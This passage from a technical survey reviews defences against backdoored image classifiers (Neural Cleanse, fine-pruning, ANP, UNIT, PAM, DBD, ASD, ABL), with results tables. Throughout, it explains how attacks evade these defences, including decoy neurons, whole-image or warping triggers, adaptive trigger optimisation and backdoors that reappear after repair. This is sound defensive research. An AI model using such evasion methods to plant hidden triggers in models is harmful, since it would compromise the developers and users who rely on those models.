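Neural Cleanse flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. The next smallest pattern, 57, has an index of only 1.35. Medians are useful because an outlier hardly affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, the smallest pattern, 12, would inflate the spread and score only about 3.

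Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, four made with BadNets and two with TrojanNN. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. For the BadNets models, the search found a pattern in the same place as the real trigger. For the TrojanNN models, it found much smaller patterns elsewhere in the image, which shows that the smallest pattern that activates a backdoor may not be the attacker's. In one case, the pattern it found had an L1 norm of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger.

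In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. If pattern sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 classes would cross the threshold by chance, but none did in the clean version of this model. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that the threshold of 2 sometimes produces very high false positive rates.

### Unlearning the recovered pattern

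To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues add the recovered pattern to clean images, keep the correct labels, and train the model on them. In most of their experiments, they made a single pass over a tenth of the original training data, with the pattern added to a fifth of those images. The table compares this with a single pass on clean images alone.

| Model | Attack success before (%) | After training with the pattern (%) | After training on clean images only (%) |
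|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, BadNets | 99.90 | 0.57 | 93.37 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 97.40 | 0.14 | 95.69 |
| Faces (1,283 people), BadNets | 97.20 | 6.70 | 95.10 |
| Faces (65 people), BadNets | 97.03 | 6.09 | 93.30 |
| Faces, TrojanNN square | 99.90 | 3.70 | 10.91 |
| Faces, TrojanNN watermark | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Removing the BadNets backdoor clearly depended on the recovered pattern. TrojanNN's backdoor largely disappeared even without the pattern, perhaps because the attack depends on a few specially adjusted neurons. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on traffic signs.

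Wang and colleagues also tried using the recovered pattern to choose which neurons to prune. This worked for BadNets but not for the TrojanNN square, where pruning 30% of the neurons in one layer reduced the recovered pattern's success rate to 10.1% but left the real trigger's at 87.3%. A defender, who has only the recovered pattern to test with, would have thought the repair had worked.

### Triggers that are not small and fixed

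The test assumes that one small pattern activates the backdoor on every image. A large trigger breaks this assumption, so its pattern no longer stands out by size from those of clean classes. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, Neural Cleanse stopped detecting square triggers once they were larger than 14 by 14. A faint trigger can also count as large if it covers the whole image. The values of a mask set to 0.1 at every pixel sum to 102, compared with 16 for a solid 4 by 4 patch.

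The input-aware attack uses a separate trigger for each image, so it may leave no common pattern for the search to find. WaNet warps the image, and no fixed picture laid over an image can reproduce the way it moves pixels. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023), a related search found small patterns for WaNet's target class, but equally small ones for clean classes. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, make a similar objection about triggers that change an image's style.

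The search can also go wrong with an ordinary patch. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), it sometimes settles on a poor solution and misses the patch. It can even find a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one recovered pattern looked like an aeroplane.

Defenders can counter some attacks with more computation. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same class, one round of search and repair removed only one of them, but three rounds reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%. If a trigger works only on images from one class, the defender has to search every pair of classes. Backdoors for many classes are harder to counter because small patterns are then no longer unusual. The anomaly index became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes were affected.

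### Fine-pruning and shared neurons

Fine-pruning repairs a model without looking for the trigger. Gu and colleagues had noticed that the BadNets trigger activates neurons that are inactive on clean images. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, therefore run clean images through the network, rank the neurons in the last convolutional layer by their average activation, and remove them one by one, starting with the least active. They stop when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, then fine-tune the remaining network on clean images.

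Pruning usually first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered images activate, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate drops. After that, it starts to remove neurons the normal task needs. The defender can measure only clean accuracy, so cannot tell when the second stage is over. When the loss of accuracy was limited to 4%, pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

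An attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor share neurons with the normal task. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg did this by pruning a clean network, training the remaining network on poisoned data, and then putting the removed neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes the decoys first. In the face-recognition network, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy fell below 23%.

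Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness. It changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on some of the training images, so a backdoor neuron that is inactive on clean images stays as it was. If the backdoor shares neurons with the normal task, clean images activate them, and fine-tuning can disturb the backdoor. Fine-pruning combines the two methods because pruning can remove the inactive neurons that fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

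| Attack success rate (%) | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The traffic-sign attack is harder to stop because any wrong answer counts as a success. About 40% of its effect survived when the same neurons served both the normal task and the trigger. Training on clean images rewards what a shared neuron does for the normal task but doesn't directly penalise its response to the trigger. Pruning can't separate the two either, because it keeps or removes the whole neuron.

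### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, chose neurons to prune by their sensitivity to weight changes rather than by low activation. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited fraction, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks then made more mistakes than a clean network, and most of these mistakes were predictions of the target class, even though no image contained the trigger. The scaling can activate a backdoor neuron that is normally inactive.

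Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) gives every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi|\le\varepsilon} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the harmful changes to them, each limited to $\varepsilon$. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second lowers the masks of neurons through which small changes do the most damage. The defender then removes every neuron with a mask below 0.2. The ResNet-18 network in the experiments has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the defender has few values to learn and 500 clean images are enough.

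Against six attacks on CIFAR-10, ANP reduced the average attack success rate from 97.6% to about 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.47 percentage points. Fine-pruning with the same images left the average attack success rate at 21.3%, mainly because it failed against Blended and the input-aware attacks.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got much worse results from ANP in *From Toxic to Trustworthy*. The attack success rate after repair averaged 18.42% and accuracy fell by more than 10 points, although they gave ANP 5% of the training data instead of 1%. One of Wu and Wang's own tests also suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings, although they describe it as insensitive. When they searched for the harmful changes in ten steps instead of one, the success rate left after repairing a Blended model rose from 0.46% to 31.34%.

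### How far fine-tuning alone can go

Published results for plain fine-tuning vary even more. Wu and Wang found that it left an average attack success rate of 12.4% at one learning rate and 3.0% at twice that rate, while clean accuracy fell by 3.5 and 7.0 points respectively. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced accuracy by only 0.02 points but left a success rate of 60.62%. The attacks and amounts of data differ, but the results show the same trade-off that Ji, Liu and colleagues found with the programmable trojan, in which gentle training preserves the backdoor as well as the model's other behaviour.

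Newer methods try to direct the changes at the backdoor. I-BAU alternates between finding a small change to the images that misleads the model and training the model to resist it. FT-SAM computes each correction after shifting the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, which tends to alter backdoor neurons more. FST pushes the weights of the final layer away from their old values, so the features from earlier layers have to change too. SEAM trains the model on wrongly labelled images until it loses both the normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task.

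### UNIT

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UNIT*, address shared neurons by limiting their activity instead of removing them. They found that triggered images push backdoor neurons to much higher values than clean images do, including in attacks that hide this difference at the level of a whole layer. UNIT therefore sets a ceiling $\sigma_k$ for each neuron $k$ and replaces its activity $F_k(x)$ with

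$$\min\big(F_k(x),\, \sigma_k\big)$$

A shared neuron can still do its normal work below the ceiling.

The ceilings start at the average activity on clean images plus four standard deviations. UNIT then lowers them by minimising the ordinary loss plus $\alpha\|\sigma\|_1$, a penalty on high ceilings. After each step it checks accuracy on held-out clean images. If accuracy has dropped by no more than the defender's limit, 2 points by default, it doubles $\alpha$ to tighten the ceilings faster; otherwise it halves $\alpha$. Fifty steps are usually enough, and the repair takes about 20 seconds.

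Separate ceilings matter because the backdoor relies on some neurons more than others. Against DFST, an attack that uses a change of style as its trigger, a uniform rule left the attack's success rate at 20% and clean accuracy at 90%. A stricter uniform rule cut the success rate to 4% but also cut accuracy to 40%. UNIT reached the same 4% success rate with 91.6% accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues compared UNIT with other repairs on CIFAR-10, giving each 5% of the clean training data. The table shows the attack success rate after repair by seven of the methods, for five of the 14 attacks and averaged over all 14. The trigger in the Reflection attack is a faint reflection, like one from a window.

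| Repair | BadNets (%) | Input-aware (%) | WaNet (%) | SIG (%) | Reflection (%) | Average attack success (%) | Average clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 97.96 | 99.80 | 99.80 | 99.33 | 98.39 | 94.26 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.78 | 2.92 | 2.85 | 63.94 | 74.77 | 28.37 | 90.57 |
| Fine-pruning | 3.52 | 82.20 | 1.48 | 1.03 | 84.51 | 20.22 | 89.67 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.34 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 97.88 | 93.31 | 18.80 | 91.36 |
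| ANP | 3.26 | 5.49 | 0.61 | 36.79 | 93.28 | 27.31 | 91.01 |
| I-BAU | 3.66 | 62.45 | 12.01 | 22.11 | 87.85 | 24.36 | 90.02 |
| SEAM | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.44 | 0.68 | 21.37 | 8.08 | 91.48 |
| UNIT | 0.78 | 1.03 | 2.44 | 1.74 | 6.63 | 3.20 | 91.77 |

Neural Cleanse does well here against the input-aware attack and WaNet, even though it should not be able to reconstruct their triggers. But plain fine-tuning also removes nearly all of both backdoors, so the pattern Neural Cleanse recovered may have contributed little. Its failures on SIG and Reflection are closer to what the theory predicts, since both triggers spread over the whole image.

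UNIT has the best average, but its developers ran the comparison, and they could not reproduce the 0.28% attack success rate that Wu and Wang had reported for SIG after applying ANP. UNIT's weakest result was 15.03%, against Adap-Blend, an attack designed to make poisoned and clean images look alike inside the network. UNIT also lowered the accuracy of clean models by 0.3 to 2.8 points, which matters because a defender may apply it to a model that has no backdoor.

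Cheng and colleagues report that UNIT also withstood three adaptive attacks. However, a ceiling on neuron activations would not directly stop a backdoor that works by silencing neurons, a possibility Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg raised in 2018.

### Whether the backdoor comes back

A low attack success rate after repair may mean that the backdoor is gone or only that the trigger no longer activates it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether the backdoor was gone by briefly retraining repaired models on data that included a few poisoned images. ANP and FST had both reduced the attack success rate to very low levels, but after retraining it rose by an average of about 82 percentage points for ANP and about 85 for FST. I-BAU, FT-SAM and BTI-DBF, a repair based on reconstructed triggers, also failed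 the test.

Two controls make this convincing. Clean models did not learn the backdoor from the same retraining, so the repaired models must have kept something of it. Models that Min and colleagues repaired using the real trigger with correct labels also stayed safe, so a lasting repair is possible. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, describing the original backdoor as dormant in defended models. The alternative triggers that Abad, Franch and colleagues found in 2026 are further evidence for this conclusion.

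The retraining test is mainly diagnostic, because an attacker who can retrain the repaired model could probably plant a new backdoor anyway. The risk is more realistic if the owner later fine-tunes the model on outside data, since a few poisoned images in that data might be enough.

Min and colleagues attribute the relapse to how little the repairs change the model. They mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original in varying proportions. For ordinary repairs, the attack success rate passed 20% when the original made up a little over half of the mixture, whereas for models repaired with the real trigger it stayed low until the original made up more than 80%.

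Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), moves the weights further away. If $W_0$ are the backdoored weights and $W$ the current ones, PAM computes each training correction at

$$W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2}$$

PAM computes each correction at a point that lies a step of length $\rho$ from $W$ back towards the backdoored model, where more of the backdoor is active and training has more to correct. It then applies the correction to $W$. The training data consists of clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled.

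On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning and a ResNet-18 network, the average attack success rate was 2.24% after PAM and 4.55% after the retraining test. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset of smaller ImageNet pictures, the attack success rate was 7.48% after retraining, although Min and colleagues summarise the results as below 4.5% on all datasets. PAM needs a usable reconstruction of the trigger, and they tested it only against attacks that poison data, so it remains untested against WaNet and the input-aware attack.

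### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use these repairs largely as standard tests for new attacks. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) uses 17 defences, including Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning, ANP, plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM, I-BAU and FST, but not UNIT. Jin and colleagues still included Neural Cleanse when they evaluated Poison-then-Hide in 2026.

BackdoorBench's common code makes such comparisons easier, but its default settings don't suit every dataset. In the 2025 experiments, FT-SAM with the default settings reduced clean accuracy on a 200-class version of ImageNet to 46.5%, so the researchers had to shorten the training.

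## Decoupling-based defence through features learned without labels

Fine-pruning, UNIT and similar methods repair a model that already contains a backdoor. A developer who trains a model in-house and gets only the dataset from outside can instead try to stop the backdoor from forming. The decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD) of Huang and colleagues does this by training the backbone without labels.

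### Where poisoned images lie in feature space

Huang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with BadNets and another on images poisoned with the label-consistent attack. They then plotted each network's features in two dimensions, with similar images close together. In both networks, the poisoned images formed their own cluster. The BadNets images came from classes such as frogs, ships and dogs, but training had grouped them because they shared a trigger and a label.

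When they trained the same architecture on the same pictures without labels, a frog with the trigger lay among the ordinary frogs. They used SimCLR, a contrastive method that makes two altered copies of every picture. For copies $i$ and $j$ of one picture, with features $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_i, z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(s(z_i, z_k)/\tau\big)}$$

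where $s$ is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. No label appears in the formula, so a false one cannot influence the backbone. The alterations also help. SimCLR crops, recolours and blurs the copies at random, which often removes or distorts a small patch and makes it an unreliable clue for matching them.

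The label-consistent attack needs a further explanation because its poisoned images do belong to the target class. Huang and colleagues suggest that the adversarial perturbations make these images resemble various other classes to a network, so their features scatter when the network learns without labels.

Some older defences search for the cluster of poisoned images. Activation clustering groups the images in each class by their features and discards a suspicious group. In Huang and colleagues' test, it removed all 2,500 BadNets images, along with about 5,000 clean ones. It missed WaNet's poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 99.02% of the time on a network trained on the remaining data.

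### The three stages of DBD

DBD trains the network in three stages:

1. Train the backbone on all the images with SimCLR, without labels.
2. Freeze the backbone and train the head on all the images with their labels. Rank the images by loss and keep the half with the lowest loss as the trusted half.
3. Fine-tune the whole network by semi-supervised learning, using the labels of the trusted half only.

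The ranking works because a poisoned image of a frog labelled "aeroplane" still has the features of a frog. The head was trained on thousands of correctly labelled frogs with similar features, so it predicts "frog", and the loss on the false label is high. Huang and colleagues use MixMatch for the third stage, a semi-supervised method that trains on blends of pairs of images. DBD ranks the images again after every pass through the data, so an image can regain or lose its label.

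For the head, Huang and colleagues borrowed a loss from research on mislabelled data, symmetric cross-entropy. Let $p_k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$, and let $q_k$ be 1 for the given label $y$ and 0 for every other class. With the weights they chose,

$$L_{\text{SCE}} = -0.1\sum_k q_k\log p_k \;-\; \sum_k p_k\log q_k$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss, $-\log p_y$. The second sum swaps the prediction and the label, so it contains $\log 0$, which is negative infinity. Programs replace $\log 0$ with a fixed number $-c$, which makes the second sum $c(1-p_y)$.

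The reversed part of the loss changes which images the head learns from. The ordinary loss corrects the label's score in proportion to $1-p_y$, and the reversed part in proportion to $p_y(1-p_y)$. Suppose the head gives a poisoned frog's false label a probability of 0.02 and a clean but difficult image's true label a probability of 0.5. The ordinary corrections are 0.98 and 0.5, so the false label gets the larger one. The reversed corrections are about 0.02 and 0.25 (times $c$), so the clean image's is almost 13 times as large. The head therefore learns mostly from labels that fit the features, which leaves the poisoned images with a high loss.

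Huang and colleagues counted very few poisoned images among the 25,000 trusted ones: 8 for BadNets, 6 for Blended, 38 for WaNet and 13 for the label-consistent attack. Two other losses for mislabelled data worked about as well, so DBD does not depend on this particular loss.

### Results and what produces them

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and a 30-class subset of ImageNet with 38,939 training images. The attacker poisoned 5% of the data. Huang and colleagues ran WaNet by altering only the dataset, although its inventors had assumed that the attacker controlled training. On the ImageNet subset, the attack needed a finer and stronger warp to succeed.

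| Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy, no defence (%) | Clean accuracy, DBD (%) | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, DBD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 94.92 | 92.41 | 100.00 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 94.14 | 92.18 | 98.25 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.29 | 91.20 | 98.64 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 80.23 | 80.99 | 90.49 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet subset, Blended | 82.07 | 81.63 | 95.57 | 0.16 |
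| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 80.98 | 82.05 | 96.22 | 0.33 |

DBD left a lower attack success rate than neural attention distillation, which also needs clean images, in five of these six cases. Huang and colleagues say that clean accuracy fell by less than two points against attacks that change labels, but on CIFAR-10 the loss was between 2.0 and 3.1 points. The loss reached 5.2 points in one test with the label-consistent attack, where the attack success rate fell to 0.01%.

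They also ran an ablation study of the method on CIFAR-10. The next table gives clean accuracy under BadNets and the attack success rates for BadNets and two other attacks.

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | BadNets (%) | Blended (%) | WaNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone trained with labels, later stages unchanged | 93.66 | 100.00 | 99.93 | 98.40 |
| Label-free backbone, head trained with ordinary loss | 82.25 | 5.20 | 12.19 | 9.48 |
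| Label-free backbone, head trained with symmetric cross-entropy | 82.34 | 5.12 | 6.24 | 7.08 |
| Full DBD | 92.41 | 0.96 | 1.73 | 0.39 |

Without the label-free first stage, the backdoor returns in full, even with the filtering and semi-supervised stages in place. A backbone trained with labels has already linked the trigger to the target class, so poisoned images probably get a low loss and pass into the trusted half. Training only a head on a label-free backbone is enough to remove most of the attack's effect. Some of the remaining 5% is ordinary error, since an 82% accurate classifier would put about 2% of images from other classes in the target class if its mistakes were spread evenly.

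The last stage mainly restores accuracy, adding about ten points, and further lowers the attack success rate. Symmetric cross-entropy makes a clear difference for Blended but hardly any for BadNets.

### The adaptive attack

Huang and colleagues also designed an attack against DBD. The attacker trains a backbone $\varphi$ without labels, then searches for a trigger $t$ that makes the poisoned images cluster even there:

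$$\min_t\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} d\big(\varphi(T_t(x)),\, \mu_t\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(\mu_t,\, \mu_k)$$

Here $T_t(x)$ is an image with the trigger, $M$ is the number of images the attacker poisons, $\mu_t$ is the average of their features, $\mu_k$ is the average for class $k$, and $d$ is distance. The first term draws the poisoned images together, and the second pushes $\mu_t$ away from the $K$ ordinary classes. The attack succeeded 99.70% of the time against an undefended network and 1.02% against DBD.

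In the test, the attacker has the entire clean dataset, knows the architecture and may change every pixel, but optimises the trigger on only one trained backbone. The defender then trains a new backbone from a different random start, which Huang and colleagues think is probably why the attack fails. A stronger attack could optimise the trigger on several backbones at once, much as Poison-then-Hide uses several copies of an encoder. Huang and colleagues also don't report whether the poisoned images formed a cluster in the attacker's own backbone. If they didn't, the search had failed before the defender applied DBD.

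### Attacks that get past DBD

DBD fails against some existing attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) found in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* that the input-aware attack succeeded against DBD 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on the GTSRB traffic signs. The Blended attack also succeeded 100% of the time on their ImageNet subset, where Huang and colleagues had measured a success rate of 0.16%.

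In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) repeated each CIFAR-10 test five times and each Tiny-ImageNet test three times. Their low-frequency attack uses a trigger without sharp detail.

| Attack | DBD on CIFAR-10, attack success (%) | DBD on Tiny-ImageNet, attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.24 | 98.93 |
| Blended | 7.25 | 99.87 |
| Label-consistent | 3.85 | – |
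| WaNet | 2.42 | 99.41 |
| SSBA | 10.91 | 96.81 |
| Adap-Blend | 6.06 | 98.69 |
| Input-aware | 99.82 | 99.86 |
| Low-frequency | 96.69 | 96.04 |

On CIFAR-10, these results confirm most of what Huang and colleagues reported. DBD also does well against Adap-Blend, which succeeded 75% and 96% of the time against two newer defences in the same study. Adap-Blend disguises poisoned images in the features that ordinary training produces, and DBD does not rely on those features.

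*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) reports a success rate of only 8.48% for the input-aware attack against DBD. This is hard to believe, because the paper also reports that DBD's filter kept only 21.48% of the input-aware poisoned images out of the trusted half, so nearly 2,000 of the 2,500 kept their false labels. Those images would make up almost 8% of the trusted half, compared with 5% of the original dataset. Several other DBD scores in the same comparison match Huang and colleagues' figures to the second decimal place, which suggests that not all of them come from new runs.

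Gao and colleagues blame the defence's failures on the second stage, in which the head trains on every label, including the false ones. But the head receives only the frozen backbone's features, so it can learn to respond to a trigger only if those features carry some trace of it. Training the backbone without labels therefore does not always remove that trace.

The failure on Tiny-ImageNet is harder to explain, since even BadNets succeeds there. One possible cause is that the dataset has 200 classes instead of ten. If the backbone cannot tell 20 similar kinds of animal apart, then with 5% poisoning, each correct label accounts for 4.75% of the images in that group and the target label for 5%. The head would rate the target class as most likely for the whole group, and the poisoned images would get a relatively low loss. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test this explanation. They ran DBD at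 its default settings, as did *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), so tuning might improve the result. However, a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate to guide that tuning.

Attackers can also target self-supervised learning directly. Huang and colleagues excluded such attacks on the grounds that they require control over more than the data. That is true of BadEncoder, but Carlini and Terzis only added examples to a dataset. Their attack uses false captions, which SimCLR does not use, but other attacks need no text. *FIDA* (2026) describes one by Saha and colleagues that poisons unlabelled training images with visible patches. It also describes a faint trigger designed to survive the random alterations in self-supervised training, which DBD relies on to damage triggers. *DEFUSE* (2026) adds attacks that hide the trigger in an image's frequencies or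 choose its position to make the poisoning more efficient. An attacker could combine such a trigger with false labels, so that the backbone learns the pattern in the first stage and the head links it to the target class in the second.

### ASD

Gao and colleagues replaced DBD's separate first stage with a split of the dataset that changes during training. Their method, adaptively splitting dataset-based defence (ASD), keeps a clean pool of images with labels and a polluted pool without labels. It trains one network on both pools by semi-supervised learning and updates the pools after every pass.

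The clean pool starts with ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean. For the first 60 passes, ASD adds the images with the lowest loss in each class. It grows the pool slowly because early predictions are unreliable, and faster growth let in many poisoned images. From pass 60 to 90, it takes the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class. The target class contains extra, falsely labelled images, so a fixed quota per class would be more likely to admit some of them.

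At this point accuracy is only about 80%, because clean but difficult images have a high loss and stay in the polluted pool with the poisoned ones. ASD separates the two by how fast the network can learn them. It copies the network, with weights $\theta$, and trains the copy for one pass on the entire dataset with all its labels, which gives weights $\theta'$. For each image it then computes the drop in loss,

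$$\Delta(x) = L_{\text{SCE}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) - L_{\text{SCE}}\big(f_{\theta'}(x), y\big)$$

ASD trains a copy of the model for one pass over the training data and measures how much the loss on each image falls. A trigger is easy to learn, so the loss on a poisoned image might fall from 9 to almost 0, while the loss on a clean image of a cat in an odd pose might only fall from 9 to 8. ASD adds the images with the smallest drop to the clean pool and discards the copy, which has probably learned the backdoor.

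| Dataset | DBD, clean accuracy (%) | DBD, attack success (%) | ASD, clean accuracy (%) | ASD, attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 17.0 | 93.3 | 1.1 |
| GTSRB | 90.8 | 33.4 | 97.0 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet subset | 82.0 | 18.4 | 82.7 | 0.3 |

These are averages over six attacks. DBD's high attack success rates come almost entirely from the few attacks it failed to stop. ASD stopped all six but, unlike DBD, it needs clean starting images. When four of the 100 starting images for CIFAR-10 were poisoned, the Blended attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and the label-consistent attack 98.9%. A defender without trusted images can start from 100 images from another dataset. In four tests on CIFAR-10, starting from ImageNet images kept the attack success rate below 4%.

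Gao and colleagues' adaptive attack searches for a trigger that should make the loss on poisoned images fall slowly. It succeeded only 1.4% of the time, but it has the same weakness as the adaptive attack on DBD, because the attacker optimises the trigger on a separate, clean model. Gao and colleagues suspect that such a trigger transfers poorly to the network the defender trains.

### Computing cost and accuracy on clean data

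DBD is slow because it trains the network twice, both times with methods that need more computation than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues measured 12.7 hours for DBD, including 8.3 for the label-free stage, and 2.8 hours for ASD. On their ImageNet subset, DBD took 62 hours and ASD 7.5. Zhao and Wressnegger found that DBD took 12 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 14 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet (more than five days) and 39 times as long on GTSRB.

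A defender who doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned faces this drawback even when the dataset is clean, and also loses some accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger found that DBD lowered accuracy on clean datasets from 94.64% to 92.32% for CIFAR-10, from 98.36% to 93.38% for GTSRB and from 62.22% to 51.81% for Tiny-ImageNet.

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, from 91.19% to 70.10% with DBD and to 85.96% with ASD. They attribute such losses to methods that treat part of the data as poisoned even when none is. This cannot fully explain DBD's loss, because DBD sets aside half the labels whether or not the data is poisoned, yet it reached 86.94% in the same study when 10% of the images carried the BadNets trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger's average over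 several runs is probably the better guide.

Both 2026 papers propose defences that do not use label-free training. Zhao and Wressnegger first train the network on all the labels and record how uncertain it is about each image over 40 passes. The network quickly becomes confident about poisoned images, so they keep the most uncertain images, about 55% of the dataset, and train a new network on those. DBD instead treats the images with the lowest loss as clean, which works only because its backbone was trained without labels. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger's method had an average attack success rate of 1.84% and clean accuracy of 94.38%, and took about as long as ordinary training.

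Zhu and colleagues add a small side branch to the network, which picks up the trigger before the deeper main branch does. Extra loss terms keep the two branches apart, and the defender removes the side branch after training. With this defence, five attacks on CIFAR-10 each succeeded at most 1.33% of the time. A shallow branch may not be able to capture triggers that carry more meaning, so Zhu and colleagues leave attacks that use them to future work.

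## DLP, a defence that learns, unlearns and relearns

DBD keeps false labels away from the backbone so that the backdoor cannot form there. Other training defences, including DLP (decoupled learning process), instead train the network on all the labels, let it learn the backdoor, and identify poisoned images by how quickly the network learns them. DLP revises Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a defence from 2021.

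### Networks learn triggers early

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, one at a time, and compared the average loss on clean and poisoned images during ordinary training. The loss on poisoned images fell much faster for every attack, and for six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data. The slower three were SIG, Latent Backdoor and feature collision, which alters images so that their features match those of another picture. In general, the loss on poisoned images fell faster for attacks that succeeded more often. It also fell faster at higher poisoning rates.

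A clean dataset contains many difficult images, such as half-hidden cats, and a network needs many passes to learn them. Poisoned images share one pattern and one label, which makes them much easier to learn. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either works less often or requires more poisoned images.

Simply discarding the images with the lowest loss doesn't work well. Some poisoned images still have a high loss, and attacks such as TrojanNN and the input-aware attack can succeed even if only 50 or 100 poisoned images remain. As training continues, many clean images also reach a low loss. When Li and colleagues took the 1% of CIFAR-10 with the lowest loss after 20 passes, only 26% of those images carried the BadNets trigger.

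### Anti-Backdoor Learning

ABL widens the gap by changing the loss for the first 20 passes to

$$L_{\text{trap}} = \operatorname{sign}(L-\gamma)\cdot L$$

with $\gamma = 0.5$, the loss on an image when the network gives its label a probability of about 61%. Above the threshold, training lowers an image's loss as usual. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up, so clean images stay near 0.5. Li and colleagues say that poisoned images escape because their loss falls so fast. The size of the corrections probably helps too. It is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the label, so an image that has already reached 99% gets a push of only 0.01, compared with 0.39 at the threshold. With this change, all the images in the lowest 1% carried the BadNets trigger.

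ABL sets those 500 images aside as a set $D_b$. It then trains on the whole dataset in the ordinary way for 60 passes to recover accuracy, and spends the last 20 passes minimising

$$\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{D_c} L(f_\theta(x),y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{D_b} L(f_\theta(x),y)$$

where $D_c$ is the rest of the data. The minus sign makes the network unlearn the isolated images. With 10% poisoning, $D_c$ still contains about 4,500 poisoned images that teach the backdoor. But the formula averages each set separately, so an isolated image counts 99 times as much as any other, and unlearning outweighs what the remaining poisoned images teach.

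This last stage is essential when the isolated set is so small. Li and colleagues isolated 1% of the data, discarded those images and retrained from scratch, but the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Shuffling the labels of the isolated images left the success rate at 99.98%, while ABL reduced it to 3.04%.

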